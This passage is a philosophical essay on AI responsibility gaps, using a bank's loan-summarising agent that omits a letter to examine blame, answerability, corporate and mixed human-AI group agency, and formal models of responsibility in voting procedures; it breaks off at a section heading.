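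But this difficulty is much older than AI. A driver who looks at her phone for two seconds usually does no harm. If another driver does the same and kills a cyclist, he has been no more careless than she was. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether he deserves more blame, and machines that learn do not change that dispute.

The defenders have a better reply when the risk was worth taking. Suppose the bank tested its agent properly and found that it left out important documents less often than human assistants did. Using it was then reasonable, so nobody can be blamed for the refusal because of an earlier wrong, but the baker has still lost her loan. This is probably the best case defenders can offer Peter Königs, who asks them to say more precisely when gaps occur and why they matter.

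### Does the harm call for blame?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the refusal an accident. They compare such accidents to a crash by a sober, careful driver who had the sun in her eyes. The result may be terrible, but she has an excuse, so blame is not fitting and there is no gap in responsibility when nobody is blamed.

Some people will still feel that somebody should be to blame, and philosophers often support this feeling by imagining a human in the machine's place. Sparrow observed that a human who did what the weapon did would immediately face a war crimes charge. Under Himmelreich's definition, a gap exists only if a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison "the anthropomorphic mistake". They argue that if a machine lacks moral agency, we should compare it to a young child instead, and we see no problem when a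 young child is not to blame.

The comparison with a child is awkward because we would blame a bank that let a six-year-old summarise loan files. If the bank took every reasonable care, a medical test is a closer comparison. Even a good test sometimes gives a wrong result, and a patient may suffer badly from it, but nobody is to blame if the laboratory handled her sample correctly.

The agent's omission feels different from a wrong test result because the agent can process what a letter says. The lender had written that the record was wrong, so the baker might naturally think that somebody read the letter and ignored her. But nobody at the bank read it, and the agent is not an appropriate target for blame.

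Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, which the definition rules out.

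This is a good argument against the strict definition, since it is hard to say what it would mean for blame to be fitting when it fits nobody. It does not refute Da Silva's version, where the mismatch is between people's intuitions and what theories of responsibility allow, because people can feel that someone must be to blame even when nobody is. But Da Silva adds that the intuition should plausibly be justified, and if the bank took every reasonable care, it is not clear what would justify it.

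### Many people who owe an answer

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible for the harms it causes. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability. On this account, a person who caused a harm is answerable for it if she already had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if she was not at fault.

The main example, from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who drives carefully but, through bad luck, runs over a child. He is not to blame, but we would think badly of him if he said the death had nothing to do with him. The child's parents are entitled to ask him what happened and whether he took care. He owes them a reply, even if he can only say he did his best and failed.

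Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a mother had good reason to take her children to the beach today but didn't, she now has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, the driver's obligation to guard against accidents leaves him with a duty to do the next best thing, which includes answering the parents.

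Kiener then replaces the driver with an AI system. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for rare failures, compliance officers checked it against the standards, designers decided how many alerts the user would see, and the user was supposed to pay attention. If each of them helped cause the accident and had a duty to guard against it, the parents can ask all of them for an answer.

David Shoemaker thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would mean the lorry driver is not answerable. Kiener offers strict answerability as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, but does not claim to have proved Shoemaker wrong. Strict answerability explains less well what we expect of a tester who worked on the software three years earlier. If "cause" covers everyone whose work made some difference, very many people will owe the parents an answer,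 and most of them will have little to tell.

Kiener's account does not fill a gap in blame either. The careful driver owes the parents an answer but is not to blame, and making more people answerable does not make anyone blameworthy. Da Silva reports that Tigard would also use answerability to deal with some apparent gaps, but points out that an explanation may not be enough for someone who needs redress.

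### When a gap might be welcome

Matthias and Sparrow treat the gap as a problem, but John Danaher argued in 2022 that it can sometimes be an advantage. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator may be troubled by her decision for years. She could leave the decision to a colleague, who would then bear that burden instead. If she leaves it to a machine, nobody has to bear it, as long as people accept that nobody is responsible for the choice in the way the doctor would have been.

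Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring went further in 2023. They argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is itself bad for a person, so there is some reason to prefer a responsibility gap even when the choice is not tragic and the gap would make nobody feel better.

Both arguments assume that handing a decision to a machine reduces human responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks doubt this for people who use a machine to escape blame, because arranging that escape makes them indirectly to blame for what follows. The doctor, by contrast, may have good reasons to use the machine and does nothing wrong by using it. But the hospital still has to decide how the machine should rank patients, and that decision can be just as tragic.

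These points help little in the baker's case, because deciding whether to mention a letter is not a tragic choice, and no human assistant would need a machine to spare him the burden of making it.

### Four gaps, and a gap in control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could occur at the bank.

| Gap | What is missing | At the bank |
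|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the baker still lost her loan |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own part in what happened | The officer cannot say why she never heard of the letter |
| Public accountability | The public's ability to get an explanation from an institution | An ombudsman cannot find out why the agent left the letter out |
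| Active responsibility | People's awareness of their duties, and their ability and will to meet them, before any harm occurs | Nobody sees it as their job to check for missing letters |

Da Silva objects that these are different problems with different causes, and that calling them all responsibility gaps invites confusion. A program that explained its outputs might help the ombudsman and still leave the baker with nobody to blame. The objection seems right, and it is a good reason to keep the four apart, because showing that there is no gap in blame does not show that the ombudsman can get an explanation.

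Veluwenkamp and Hindriks propose replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with that of a control gap. They say an agent has a control gap if its causal control falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A drunk driver has a control gap when he starts the engine, whether or not he later hits anyone. An AI agent that drops one attachment in twenty has a control gap before any applicant has lost a loan, while there is still time to correct it.

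How much control an agent needs depends on how much risk it poses to other people. Some critics take this to mean that a machine is acceptable once it makes fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that the standard for machines may well be higher.

They list four ways to close a control gap. Developers could make the machine a moral agent, although nobody at the bank knows how to do this. The bank could give the officer meaningful control by teaching her how the agent tends to fail and letting her correct its summaries from the original documents. It could add a safety barrier, such as software that sends a file to a person whenever a document contradicts the bureau's record. Or a regulator could restrict the agent to small loans.

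Veluwenkamp and Hindriks claim that a control gap in an artificial agent will always be due to a failure by its enablers, and that any blameless accident falls within the range of acceptable risk. Together, these claims make it true almost by definition that somebody is to blame for every unacceptable risk. Suppose a popular scanner starts to save letters in a new format, and the agent misses half of them for a month before anyone could have known. Applicants should not have to bear such a risk, and it is strange to call it acceptable just because nobody was careless. It is more natural to say that the agent had a control gap for which nobody was to blame during that month. The practical advice is still sound, because the bank has a duty to correct the fault once it can discover it.

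### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose the bank replaces its single agent with several. One plans the assessment and hands out tasks, another labels the documents, and a third writes the summary from the documents labelled as important. A fourth checks the summary against the labels. The labelling agent marks the lender's letter as general correspondence, so the summary omits it, and the fourth agent finds no error because the summary matches the labels.

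*The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a framework in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility is gradually lost over the steps of such a workflow. At the bank, somebody connected the agents, and that person should have asked what the whole chain would do. The case can look like a responsibility cascade because the employee who instructed the planning agent did not choose the labels, and the developers of the labelling agent did not know how the bank would use them.

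If a fact has to pass through five agents, and each has an independent 2% chance of losing it, the chance that the fact survives is 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. The chain therefore loses it in nearly one file in ten, although each supplier can truthfully say that its own agent is 98% reliable. Anyone who connects the agents can do this calculation or, better, test the whole chain, and doing neither is ordinary negligence. A test is better because the errors may not be independent. If two agents run on the same language model, both may overlook the same fact.

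*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) similarly holds that the limit on large systems of agents is organisational, and that organisations have to redraw the boundaries of responsibility because improving each component will not remove the limit. The paper also mentions "semantic laundering", in which a statement gains unwarranted credibility by passing from one tool to another. This is uncertainty absorption between machines, as when "general correspondence" becomes a settled fact about the letter.

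Adding more machine supervision may not help much. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (2026) describes how people who can no longer monitor autonomous systems in real time are starting to use other autonomous systems to do it. At the bank, the checking agent was meant to provide this kind of supervision, but it relied on the same labels as the summary.

The case for a gap in blame is stronger when a chain of agents runs through several organisations. The bank's agent might query the credit bureau's agent, which queries the earlier lender's agent, although nobody designed the three to work together. Each firm could have tested its own agent carefully, and the combination could still fail in a way none of them had reason to expect. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers and is hard to assign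 to any of them. It adds that current systems cannot reliably verify an agent's identity. In an article on the website AIhub, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out that no single party controls every link and that the systems act faster than people can intervene.

Harms with no clearly responsible person can also occur without AI. Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap in AI reduces to two older issues, collective agency and the problem of many hands, where many people each contribute a little and it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Da Silva cites Pettit's example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company's checking and management routines were very poor, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. Some philosophers would blame the company itself,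 but that is harder when three companies are involved and none manages the other two.

Better records would at least show what happened. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes recording where each step came from and using the records to calculate every party's share of responsibility. In its example, software monitors an agent carrying out a web task and flags the points where failure is likely. The user's share is negligible unless the user authorised the risk or knew about it beforehand, and any remainder goes to an institution. The exact shares depend on weights that people have to agree in advance, so the calculation applies their agreement about responsibility and cannot determine who is really to blame. It is still useful to settle beforehand who takes the remainder.

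The terms of service that *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examined favour software companies by making users responsible for what an agent does, regardless of how much the agent did without them. The paper suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting an action, approving the plan, carrying it out and putting the result into use. A contract can oblige a user to pay for an agent's mistakes even if she lacked the control she would have needed to deserve the blame.

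### What is missing in the baker's case

The original bank used only one agent, and whether anyone there is to blame depends on what its staff did before the baker applied. If the directors had learned of the agent's fault from a trial, they are to blame, as before. If they never had it tested, they are to blame for not knowing, because a trial would have been cheap and thousands of applicants depended on the result. There is little gap in responsibility in either case.

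Suppose instead that they had the agent tested thoroughly, kept checking samples of its work, and used it because it made fewer omissions than people did. Nobody at the bank is to blame. The earlier lender may be, since it admitted its mistake in a letter but apparently never got the bureau's record corrected. If the lender had asked for a correction and the bureau was still processing it within a reasonable time, the refusal was an accident. The baker has suffered a real loss, but we have no good reason to insist that somebody deserves blame for it, so her case leaves no gap in blame.

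A gap in explanation remains even if the bank was faultless. A human assistant who left out the letter could have told the baker that he took it for routine correspondence, and she could have judged whether that was a reasonable mistake. On Kiener's view, the officer and the head of lending both owe her an answer. The officer can explain why they signed, and the head of lending can explain why they chose the agent, but neither can say why the letter was missing. They would have to test any explanation the agent gave. Khomkhunsorn (2025) similarly concludes in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that AI in general leaves no gap in culpability but does leave gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

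The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to close. Stephanie Collins, whose work Da Silva discusses, argues that missing duties are easier to deal with than missing blame. A bank could make one employee responsible for complaints about summaries, with access to the full files and the power to reopen an application. That employee might never learn why the agent left out the letter, but she could find it in a few minutes, and the baker would probably get her loan.

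## Can the organisation answer for what its AI systems contribute?

The baker may want more from the bank than her loan. When she tells a friend that the bank ignored her letter, she blames the bank itself, and if she complains, the bank may well write back that it is sorry. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be to blame, or whether such remarks are only shorthand for talking about its staff. The dispute matters more when AI systems do some of the staff's work, because the remarks can then refer to fewer people.

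### Many hands before AI

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's policies that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson rejected two simple solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top is often unfair, because a minister cannot know everything a ministry does, and blaming the whole organisation makes it too easy for the people in it to escape responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had contributed, and whether ignorance or pressure excused them.

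In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after mistakes by many people. She listed three further obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they find it easy to blame the computer, and software companies own their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

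*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* points out that the problem can also concern something in the future that many people would have to act together to achieve. The bank's gap in active responsibility is an example, because nobody sees it as their job to check for missing letters.

AI agents add contributions that come from no person. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that an agent's action can result from a combination of the standing instructions in its system prompt, the user's request, the text the model generates, and the output of tools and other agents. This makes Thompson's method less useful. If ten clerks each contribute a little to a mistake, an inquiry can ask all ten what they knew. If software has replaced six of them, the inquiry can question only the other four and whoever chose the software, and may find that their combined fault is small.

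### How a bank can refuse a loan

Thompson wanted to focus on the people in an organisation rather than the organisation itself. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent in its own right. He thought that only something with intentions can be morally responsible, so he had to show that a company, unlike a crowd, has intentions. *Collective forward-looking responsibility of patient advocacy organizations* explains French's distinction between aggregates and conglomerates. An aggregate, such as the people standing on a corner, is just the sum of its members, while a conglomerate, such as a clinic, stays the same clinic even after all its employees have changed.

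French located a company's intentions in what he called its corporate internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who reports to whom, and rules that determine when something people in those positions do counts as the company's decision. In Fourie's summary, the structure accomplishes "a subordination and synthesis" of individual acts and intentions. French imagined three oil executives voting on whether to join a uranium cartel, with many reports from junior staff in front of them. One executive might vote yes only in the hope of promotion, but the company still joins the cartel for a reason of its own if the vote followed the authorised procedure and the decision carries out an established policy.

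The bank's structure makes the credit officer's signature a refusal by the bank in the same way. If she wrote "refused" on a napkin at lunch, that would not count as the bank's refusal. French's account does not require a person to prepare the papers she works from, so the refusal is the bank's act even though an AI agent wrote the summary and a scoring model produced the score.

The bank refused the baker, but it did not necessarily decide to ignore the letter. If its policy tells the agent to report every document that bears on an applicant's credit, the omission went against that policy, and by French's test the bank did not intend it. Whether the bank is to blame for the refusal depends on how it came to rely on summaries that nobody checked.

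A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the company is anything more than its executives. If all three wanted to join the cartel, the company's intention seems to be just the intention they share. Christian List and Philip Pettit give a better example to support the existence of group agents, because the group in it reaches a conclusion that most of its members reject.

### A committee with an AI member

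Suppose officers at the bank used to check every summary against the full file, and an internal committee met to decide whether they should stop. The members had agreed to drop the checks if, and only if, the summaries were accurate enough and the checks delayed loans too much. The head of lending, the chief risk officer and an AI system had one vote each. The AI system was separate from the agent that wrote the summaries.

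| Member | Are the summaries accurate enough? | Do the checks delay loans too much? | Should the bank drop the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | Yes | No | No |
| Chief risk officer | No | Yes | No |
| AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers conflict because the committee accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them under its own rule. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and Pettit later generalised it as the discursive dilemma.

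If the committee voted only on the conclusion, it would keep the checks. But if a branch manager asked why, it could not give a reason that most members accept, since most think the summaries are accurate enough and most think the delays are too long. If it voted only on the premises and derived the conclusion from them, it would drop the checks and have a complete justification, although both human members think this is the wrong decision. List and Pettit also describe a procedure in which members take a trial vote, look for contradictions, and revise one of their answers.

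They proved in 2002 that, for questions linked like these, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any consistent combination of individual views, treat the members equally, settle every question by the same rule from the votes on that question alone, and always produce complete and consistent answers. A committee that wants to be consistent must therefore give something up, usually the idea that its view on each question is the majority's view.

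The dilemma also arises over time. The committee might decide in January that the summaries are accurate enough, and in March that the delays are too long. If somebody proposes in May to drop the checks, the committee's earlier decisions commit it to agreeing, even if most members now disagree. List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in this way has a point of view of its own and can be an agent.

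This affects whether the bank can answer to the baker. If she learns about the checks and asks why the bank dropped them, a committee that reasons from its premises can tell her, and she can dispute its reasons. She might argue, for example, that the accuracy figures came only from short files without letters. A committee that votes only on conclusions may be unable to give her a coherent explanation.

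### Does the AI's vote change anything?

The contradiction in the table would be the same if the third member were human, but whom we can blame would change. When each of two premises has the support of two of the three members, at least one member must accept both, because four acceptances are shared among three members. On an all-human committee, that member agreed with dropping the checks and can be asked to defend it. Here the only member who agreed is the AI system, which is not an appropriate target for blame.

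Even without AI, a group can reach a conclusion that none of its members supports, but only if the conclusion rests on at least three premises. If each of three members rejects a different premise, every premise still has a majority, so the group adopts a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit used a case like this to argue that blaming only individuals sometimes leaves a shortfall in responsibility, since each member can honestly say that she opposed what the group did. An AI member makes this shortfall possible in simpler cases.

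The two humans still have something to answer for, because they accepted a rule that let the AI's vote decide both premises, and they could have asked to reopen the question when they saw the result. If the committee's software worked out the conclusion and changed the bank's procedures overnight, they might not have had the chance to ask.

Having copies of one model on a committee can also make its decisions less reliable. Suppose each of three members is right about a question 80% of the time and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. Now suppose two of the members are copies of the same AI system that always vote alike. The third member, a human, can never change the outcome, so the committee is right only 80% of the time, although its minutes would still show three votes.

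### Groups of people and machines

According to List and Pettit, a responsible group must be consistent, able to judge what is right, and able to control what it does. The last two are the same conditions Pettit sets for anyone. A human group can meet them through its members. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether a group can still do so when some of its members are AI agents.

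The essay begins with Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk of infection. Many people made mistakes, including medical staff, managers and politicians, but for many of them the fault may have been fairly small compared with the harm. Storrs-Fox thinks only the group, here the British state, was fully culpable. The prime minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised on behalf of the state and the health service, which makes little sense if the actions of particular people were all there was to apologise for.

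Storrs-Fox then imagines a future Boeing in which AI agents work as engineers, managers and quality inspectors. The company would not automatically lose its understanding of right and wrong, because the remaining humans could provide it. But on this view, an agent is culpable for a particular action only if it could apply that understanding to that action. A group of humans and AI agents can do so only if humans play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. Having an ethics director would not be enough if every step from inspection to delivery happened without anyone who could recognise a moral reason to stop.

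The essay does not specify which roles humans must fill. At the baker's bank, a human signs every refusal, but the officer could not consider whether ignoring the letter was fair because she never heard of it. A more suitable role would be one in which a human sees the evidence against a decision and can change it. The two humans on the committee would have such a role if they knew that dropping the checks might prevent some applicants from getting loans, and could reopen the vote.

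A company that removed the humans from all its important roles to escape blame would still be indirectly to blame for what followed, because the people who made that change could have recognised the danger. This argument is less convincing if nobody decided to make the change. A bank might lose its human judgement gradually, as officers stop overriding low scores and managers stop replacing the staff who used to read the files. Even then, a bank whose directors never review how it makes decisions is neglecting something they are there to do.

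Storrs-Fox argues that the humans in a group that includes AI agents cannot always be blamed as a group of their own, because they may not form a group agent. The left-handed members of a university are not a group agent, because they have no goals as left-handers and do nothing together apart from the rest of the university. They would not become one if AI agents took over all the right-handers' jobs. Similarly, the humans at an automated bank may coordinate only through its software, and the bank as a whole may be the only group agent.

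Storrs-Fox concludes that we often have reason to require AI agents to act only as members of mixed groups, because the group can then be responsible for what they do. If an agent traded on its own account, outside any organisation, there would be no such group to bear responsibility. The proposal also depends on the group having humans in the right places, so registering an agent as part of a company would achieve nothing by itself.

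### From the officer to the industry

Storrs-Fox looks mainly at the group. Mihaela Constantinescu and Muel Kaptein, who work on business ethics, argued in 2025 that language models make the problem of many hands worse, and that we should assign responsibility for their results to many agents at many levels, taking account of how the agents affect one another. Business ethicists commonly distinguish between individuals, the organisation, and the wider system of firms and regulators. The baker's case could look like this:

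| Level | Who is there | What they might answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The officer and the head of lending | Whether they looked into faults they had reason to suspect |
| Organisation | The bank | Why it dropped the checks, and how much time it gave officers for each file |
| Wider system | The model's developer, the credit bureau, other lenders and the regulator | What they told the bank about known faults, and how quickly they corrected false records |

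One party's responsibility can also affect another's. Constantinescu and Kaptein argued in earlier work that more responsibility for a company need not mean less for its employees, and that under some conditions each increases the other. Suppose an officer finds two missing letters and reports them. The bank now knows about the fault, so it is more to blame if it does nothing. If it warns all its officers and gives them time to open the files, they gain both knowledge and control, and an officer who still never looks is more to blame than before.

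A language model can weaken control at every level. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (Constantinescu, 2025) describes a trade-off in using AI avatars, which are digital or robotic stand-ins that imitate a particular person. People use them to gain more control over an outcome, such as giving a lecture in a language they speak badly, but they give up control of the process. Similarly, the bank's agent lets the same staff process many more loans, but nobody there decides what goes into a summary.

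Constantinescu thinks a person can still be responsible for what her avatar does under four conditions, concerning her understanding of the technology, how far the model has been personalised to her, her right to veto, and her control over outcomes. Personalisation has no obvious equivalent at a bank, but the other three do. An officer who understands how summaries fail and can stop a refusal before it goes out bears much more responsibility than one who sees only the finished text. But a veto is of little use to an officer who can't tell when to use it.

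### Is the AI gap an old problem?

Constantinescu and Kaptein treat AI as a new case of many hands. Llorca Albareda reduces the whole responsibility gap to either many hands or collective agency, depending on what kind of agent an AI system is taken to be. If AI systems are moral agents and responsible for what they do, we should understand them on the model of responsible collectives such as companies. If they are moral agents without responsibility, as Floridi and Sanders think, or are not moral agents at all, only the people around them can be responsible, and the difficulty is dividing responsibility among those people.

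The two older problems also correspond to two meanings of "collective responsibility". *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* explains that the term can mean either that many individuals each bear some responsibility or that a collective, such as an organisation, bears it as a single agent. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon also trace the AI debate to older ones, but they think a central unsettled question is how much weight to give feelings such as resentment that people have in reaction to one another.

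The reduction works well for the bank. Its agent is not responsible, so whatever responsibility there is must lie with its staff, its suppliers or the bank itself, all familiar candidates. It works less well outside organisations. Suppose a retired engineer trains a small model at home on her own photographs and lets it control her garden gate. She tests it carefully, but one evening it does something nobody could have foreseen and injures a visitor. No company or other person helped her build or run it. If Matthias is right that such cases leave a gap in responsibility, this one reduces to neither of the older problems. If it leaves no gap, that is because the injury was an accident, which has nothing to do with how many people were involved.

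The same is true of a bank that is not at fault, because its staff have no blame to divide, however many there are. So Llorca Albareda is probably right about most AI systems in organisations, but a few cases need a different explanation.

Llorca Albareda accepts that AI creates new things for people to be responsible for, such as enormous databases and the criteria by which developers train a system. It also has a greater impact than other technologies because there are so many systems in so many places. Anyone looking for the cause of the missing letter might have to ask who chose the examples of good summaries used to train the model, a question with no equivalent in Thompson's inquiries into officials.

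### Is the bank more than its staff?

Many philosophers think it is harmless to talk of blaming a bank as long as nobody takes it literally. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that nobody can be responsible, in the properly ethical sense, for what another person does. In a doctoral thesis, Salviato accepts that companies can be blamed for specific actions but denies that they have any inherent moral responsibility. The thesis instead proposes two kinds of responsibility for the individuals.

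The committee's table is the best reply to the simplest form of this view, that "the committee thinks so" just means most of its members do. Suppose both humans had rejected both premises while the AI system still accepted them. The members would still be two to one against dropping the checks, but a committee that reasons from its premises would now keep the checks instead of dropping them. So the members' opinions about a decision aren't enough to determine what the committee decides.

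An individualist can correctly point out that the decision still depends entirely on the members' votes on the premises and on a rule that people adopted. List and Pettit agree that a group does nothing without its members. But a person's decisions presumably depend on her brain cells in a similar way, and we still explain what she does by her reasons. Whether we should explain what a group does by its reasons depends on how much we could explain without them. We can explain where a shared taxi goes without treating its three passengers as a group agent, but a bank that follows its lending policy for twenty years while its entire staff changes is harder to describe one person at a time.

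Companies may even have failings of their own. *Corporate Weakness of Will* asks whether a firm can literally act against its own better judgement, perhaps without any of its employees doing so. For example, a bank might resolve every January to check more files and never do it, while each employee sensibly does what her manager asks.

None of this shows that a bank feels anything, so someone who thinks that blame requires feelings can accept that groups can be agents and still refuse to blame them. But the bank can explain its policy, reopen the baker's application, pay her compensation and bring back the checks, and it will owe her those things even if everyone who worked there at the time has left. Its AI agent can do none of this by itself, so even on a fairly sceptical view of corporate blame, the bank is answerable in a way that the agent is not.

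### Does blaming the bank excuse its managers?

Thompson's worry about blaming whole organisations is serious in practice, because a company can apologise and pay a fine while the people who made the decisions keep their jobs. In 2021, for example, Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to resolve a charge that it had conspired to deceive the US aviation regulator about the 737 MAX. Prosecutors put only one former Boeing pilot on trial, and he was acquitted.

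Blaming a company does not mean blaming its managers less, as is sometimes feared, because blame is not a fixed amount to be shared out. If two people push a stranger's car into a lake, neither is less responsible because the other helped. Similarly, a manager who hid the results of a trial is just as much to blame if the bank is to blame too.

The same mistake can also protect companies. *The Myth of Zero-Sum Responsibility*, which is about health, argues that pointing to individuals' choices has been enough to block many calls for companies to make their products less harmful. Because the individual is the most visible cause, she seems to bear most of the responsibility, and people overlook how much companies and governments shape what she can do. A bank could likewise point to its credit officer's signature and leave out that it gave her sixty files a day.

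Blaming the bank should therefore lead to further questions about individuals, such as who voted on the checks, who saw the trial results and who decided how many files an officer should handle. Sometimes the answers will identify a culprit. In the committee's case, they may show that two managers argued against the decision, and it would be wrong to treat those managers as guilty just because the bank is.

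### When several firms are involved

An AI system in a bank usually depends on other companies. One developed the language model, another built the agent, a third runs the servers, and the credit bureau and the earlier lender supplied the data. None of them manages the rest. If the harm comes from how their work fits together, there may be no group agent to blame for all of it.

The philosopher Stephanie Collins distinguishes three kinds of collective. An agential collective, such as a company, has a procedure for making group decisions. The members of a teleological collective, such as the plastics lobby, share a goal and respond to one another, but have no such procedure. A diffuse collective has neither, like all the people and firms whose plastic ends up in the Great Pacific Garbage Patch.

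Collins compares two examples to tell whether a group makes decisions of its own. In one, half of Coca-Cola's board wants to call the patch "regrettable" and half wants "deplorable", and they settle on "awful". The board has decided something that no member would have chosen alone. In the other, two organisations clean up different parts of the patch and avoid interfering with each other. Anything they have "decided" together is just their separate decisions added up. The baker's bank, the bureau and the software firms are mostly like the two organisations. The bank and its software supplier may share a goal, but the earlier lender doesn't know that the agent exists.

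Collins argues that a diffuse collective can cause things but cannot have duties or deserve blame, because it cannot consider reasons or decide anything. If any of a dozen brands could have supplied the plastic, it is more accurate to say that plastics users caused the patch than to name one bottle maker. Similarly, if lenders pass on so many uncorrected errors that some applicant was bound to suffer, the lending industry might have caused the baker's refusal, but nobody could usefully demand an apology from it.

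Each company is still a group agent and can answer for its own part, including its decision to rely on the others, so none of them is excused. The bank, for example, chose its suppliers and could have asked them how often attachments go missing. Collins argues similarly that although we may not be able to blame the plastics lobby itself, each member did wrong by making itself part of a group that causes harm.

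A model's developer might object that it sells a general-purpose technology and cannot foresee every use. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find this excuse puzzling, since it is unclear why a product's harmless uses should cancel responsibility for its harmful ones. They identify six factors that make the excuse more or less persuasive. The excuse is weak if a developer knows its model tends to skip attachments but didn't tell a customer who uses the model to summarise documents.

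Another reply is to stop looking for a single responsible party. Percy and Garcez recommend treating accountability for language models as distributed and continuous, instead of assuming that one identifiable company controls an AI product. According to *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, an actor can be responsible for a harm if it had any control or influence over the events that led to it, while traditional liability rules place all the liability on one or a few parties. If the companies shared their duties, several of them might owe the baker something, whereas at present each can blame another.

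Distributed accountability can still leave her calling one organisation after another. Vallor and Vierkant warn that even the humans inside such systems are rarely in positions where the people they harm can reach them. Each organisation could be correct when the bureau tells her to write to the lender, the lender says it has already admitted its mistake, and the bank tells her to apply again.

A diffuse collective can become organised. The companies could set up a joint body with the power to correct a false record everywhere at once and to reopen the decisions that relied on it. Because that body would have a decision procedure, it could take on duties that none of the companies can carry out alone, and the baker would have one organisation to write to.

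## Can a decision procedure guarantee that someone is responsible?

A joint body with the power to reopen the baker's case would still need a procedure for deciding whether to do so. If its ten members voted unanimously against her and she complained to each of them, each could truthfully reply that their own vote had made no difference. Some logicians and computer scientists study whether a different procedure could rule out that excuse. They use "responsibility gap" in a formal sense, to mean an outcome of a group procedure for which no agent is individually responsible. Such a gap can occur in a committee of well-informed adults, even without an unpredictable machine, because it depends only on who had the power to change the outcome.

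### Who could have guaranteed a different outcome?

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) describes a decision procedure as a tree. One or more agents act at each branching point, possibly at the same time, and every path ends in either Yes or No. An agent is responsible for the outcome if, at some point on the path the group took, that agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed the other outcome whatever everyone else did.

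These strategies can be found by working backwards. The set win(a, Yes) consists of the points at which agent a can guarantee a Yes. It contains every end point marked Yes, and any earlier point at which agent a has an action that leads only to points already in the set, whatever the others do. Agent a is responsible for a No if the path to it passed through win(a, Yes).

The first example is the launch of American nuclear missiles. The President must authorise it, and two officers must then turn keys twelve feet apart at the same moment. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, because each could have prevented it alone. If the country is under attack and the President decides not to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response, because the officers might not have turned their keys even if the President had authorised the launch.

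Most people would say the President was responsible for that too. Naumov and Tao start from the principle, which Frankfurt rejected, that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. They strengthen it by requiring that the agent could have guaranteed a different outcome, not just acted differently. Their results are therefore most reliable as results about control.

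### A vote with two humans and an AI system

Suppose the bank lets the baker appeal to a panel that decides by majority and consists of a branch manager, a risk analyst and an AI system. If all three vote at the same time, no member is ever responsible for the result, because the other two can always outvote that member. This is true even of a 2–1 vote. Either member of the majority could have changed the result by voting differently, but only because of how the others happened to vote.

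Now suppose they vote openly, first the manager, then the analyst and then the AI system.

| Manager | Analyst | AI system | Result | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | Either | Grant | Nobody |
| Grant | Refuse | Grant | Grant | AI system |
| Grant | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Analyst and AI system |
| Refuse | Grant | Grant | Grant | Analyst and AI system |
| Refuse | Grant | Refuse | Refuse | AI system |
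| Refuse | Refuse | Either | Refuse | Nobody |

The manager can never guarantee a result. The analyst can guarantee one by voting the same way as him, so in the third row she could have guaranteed the loan by voting for it. When the humans disagree, the AI system can guarantee either result.

The AI system is the only responsible agent in two of the rows. That closes the formal gap, since anything that acts counts as an agent, but it does not help the baker, who has no good reason to blame the system. If the AI system voted first, only the two humans could be responsible, but there would still be a gap whenever the AI system and the first human agreed.

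### Elected dictators

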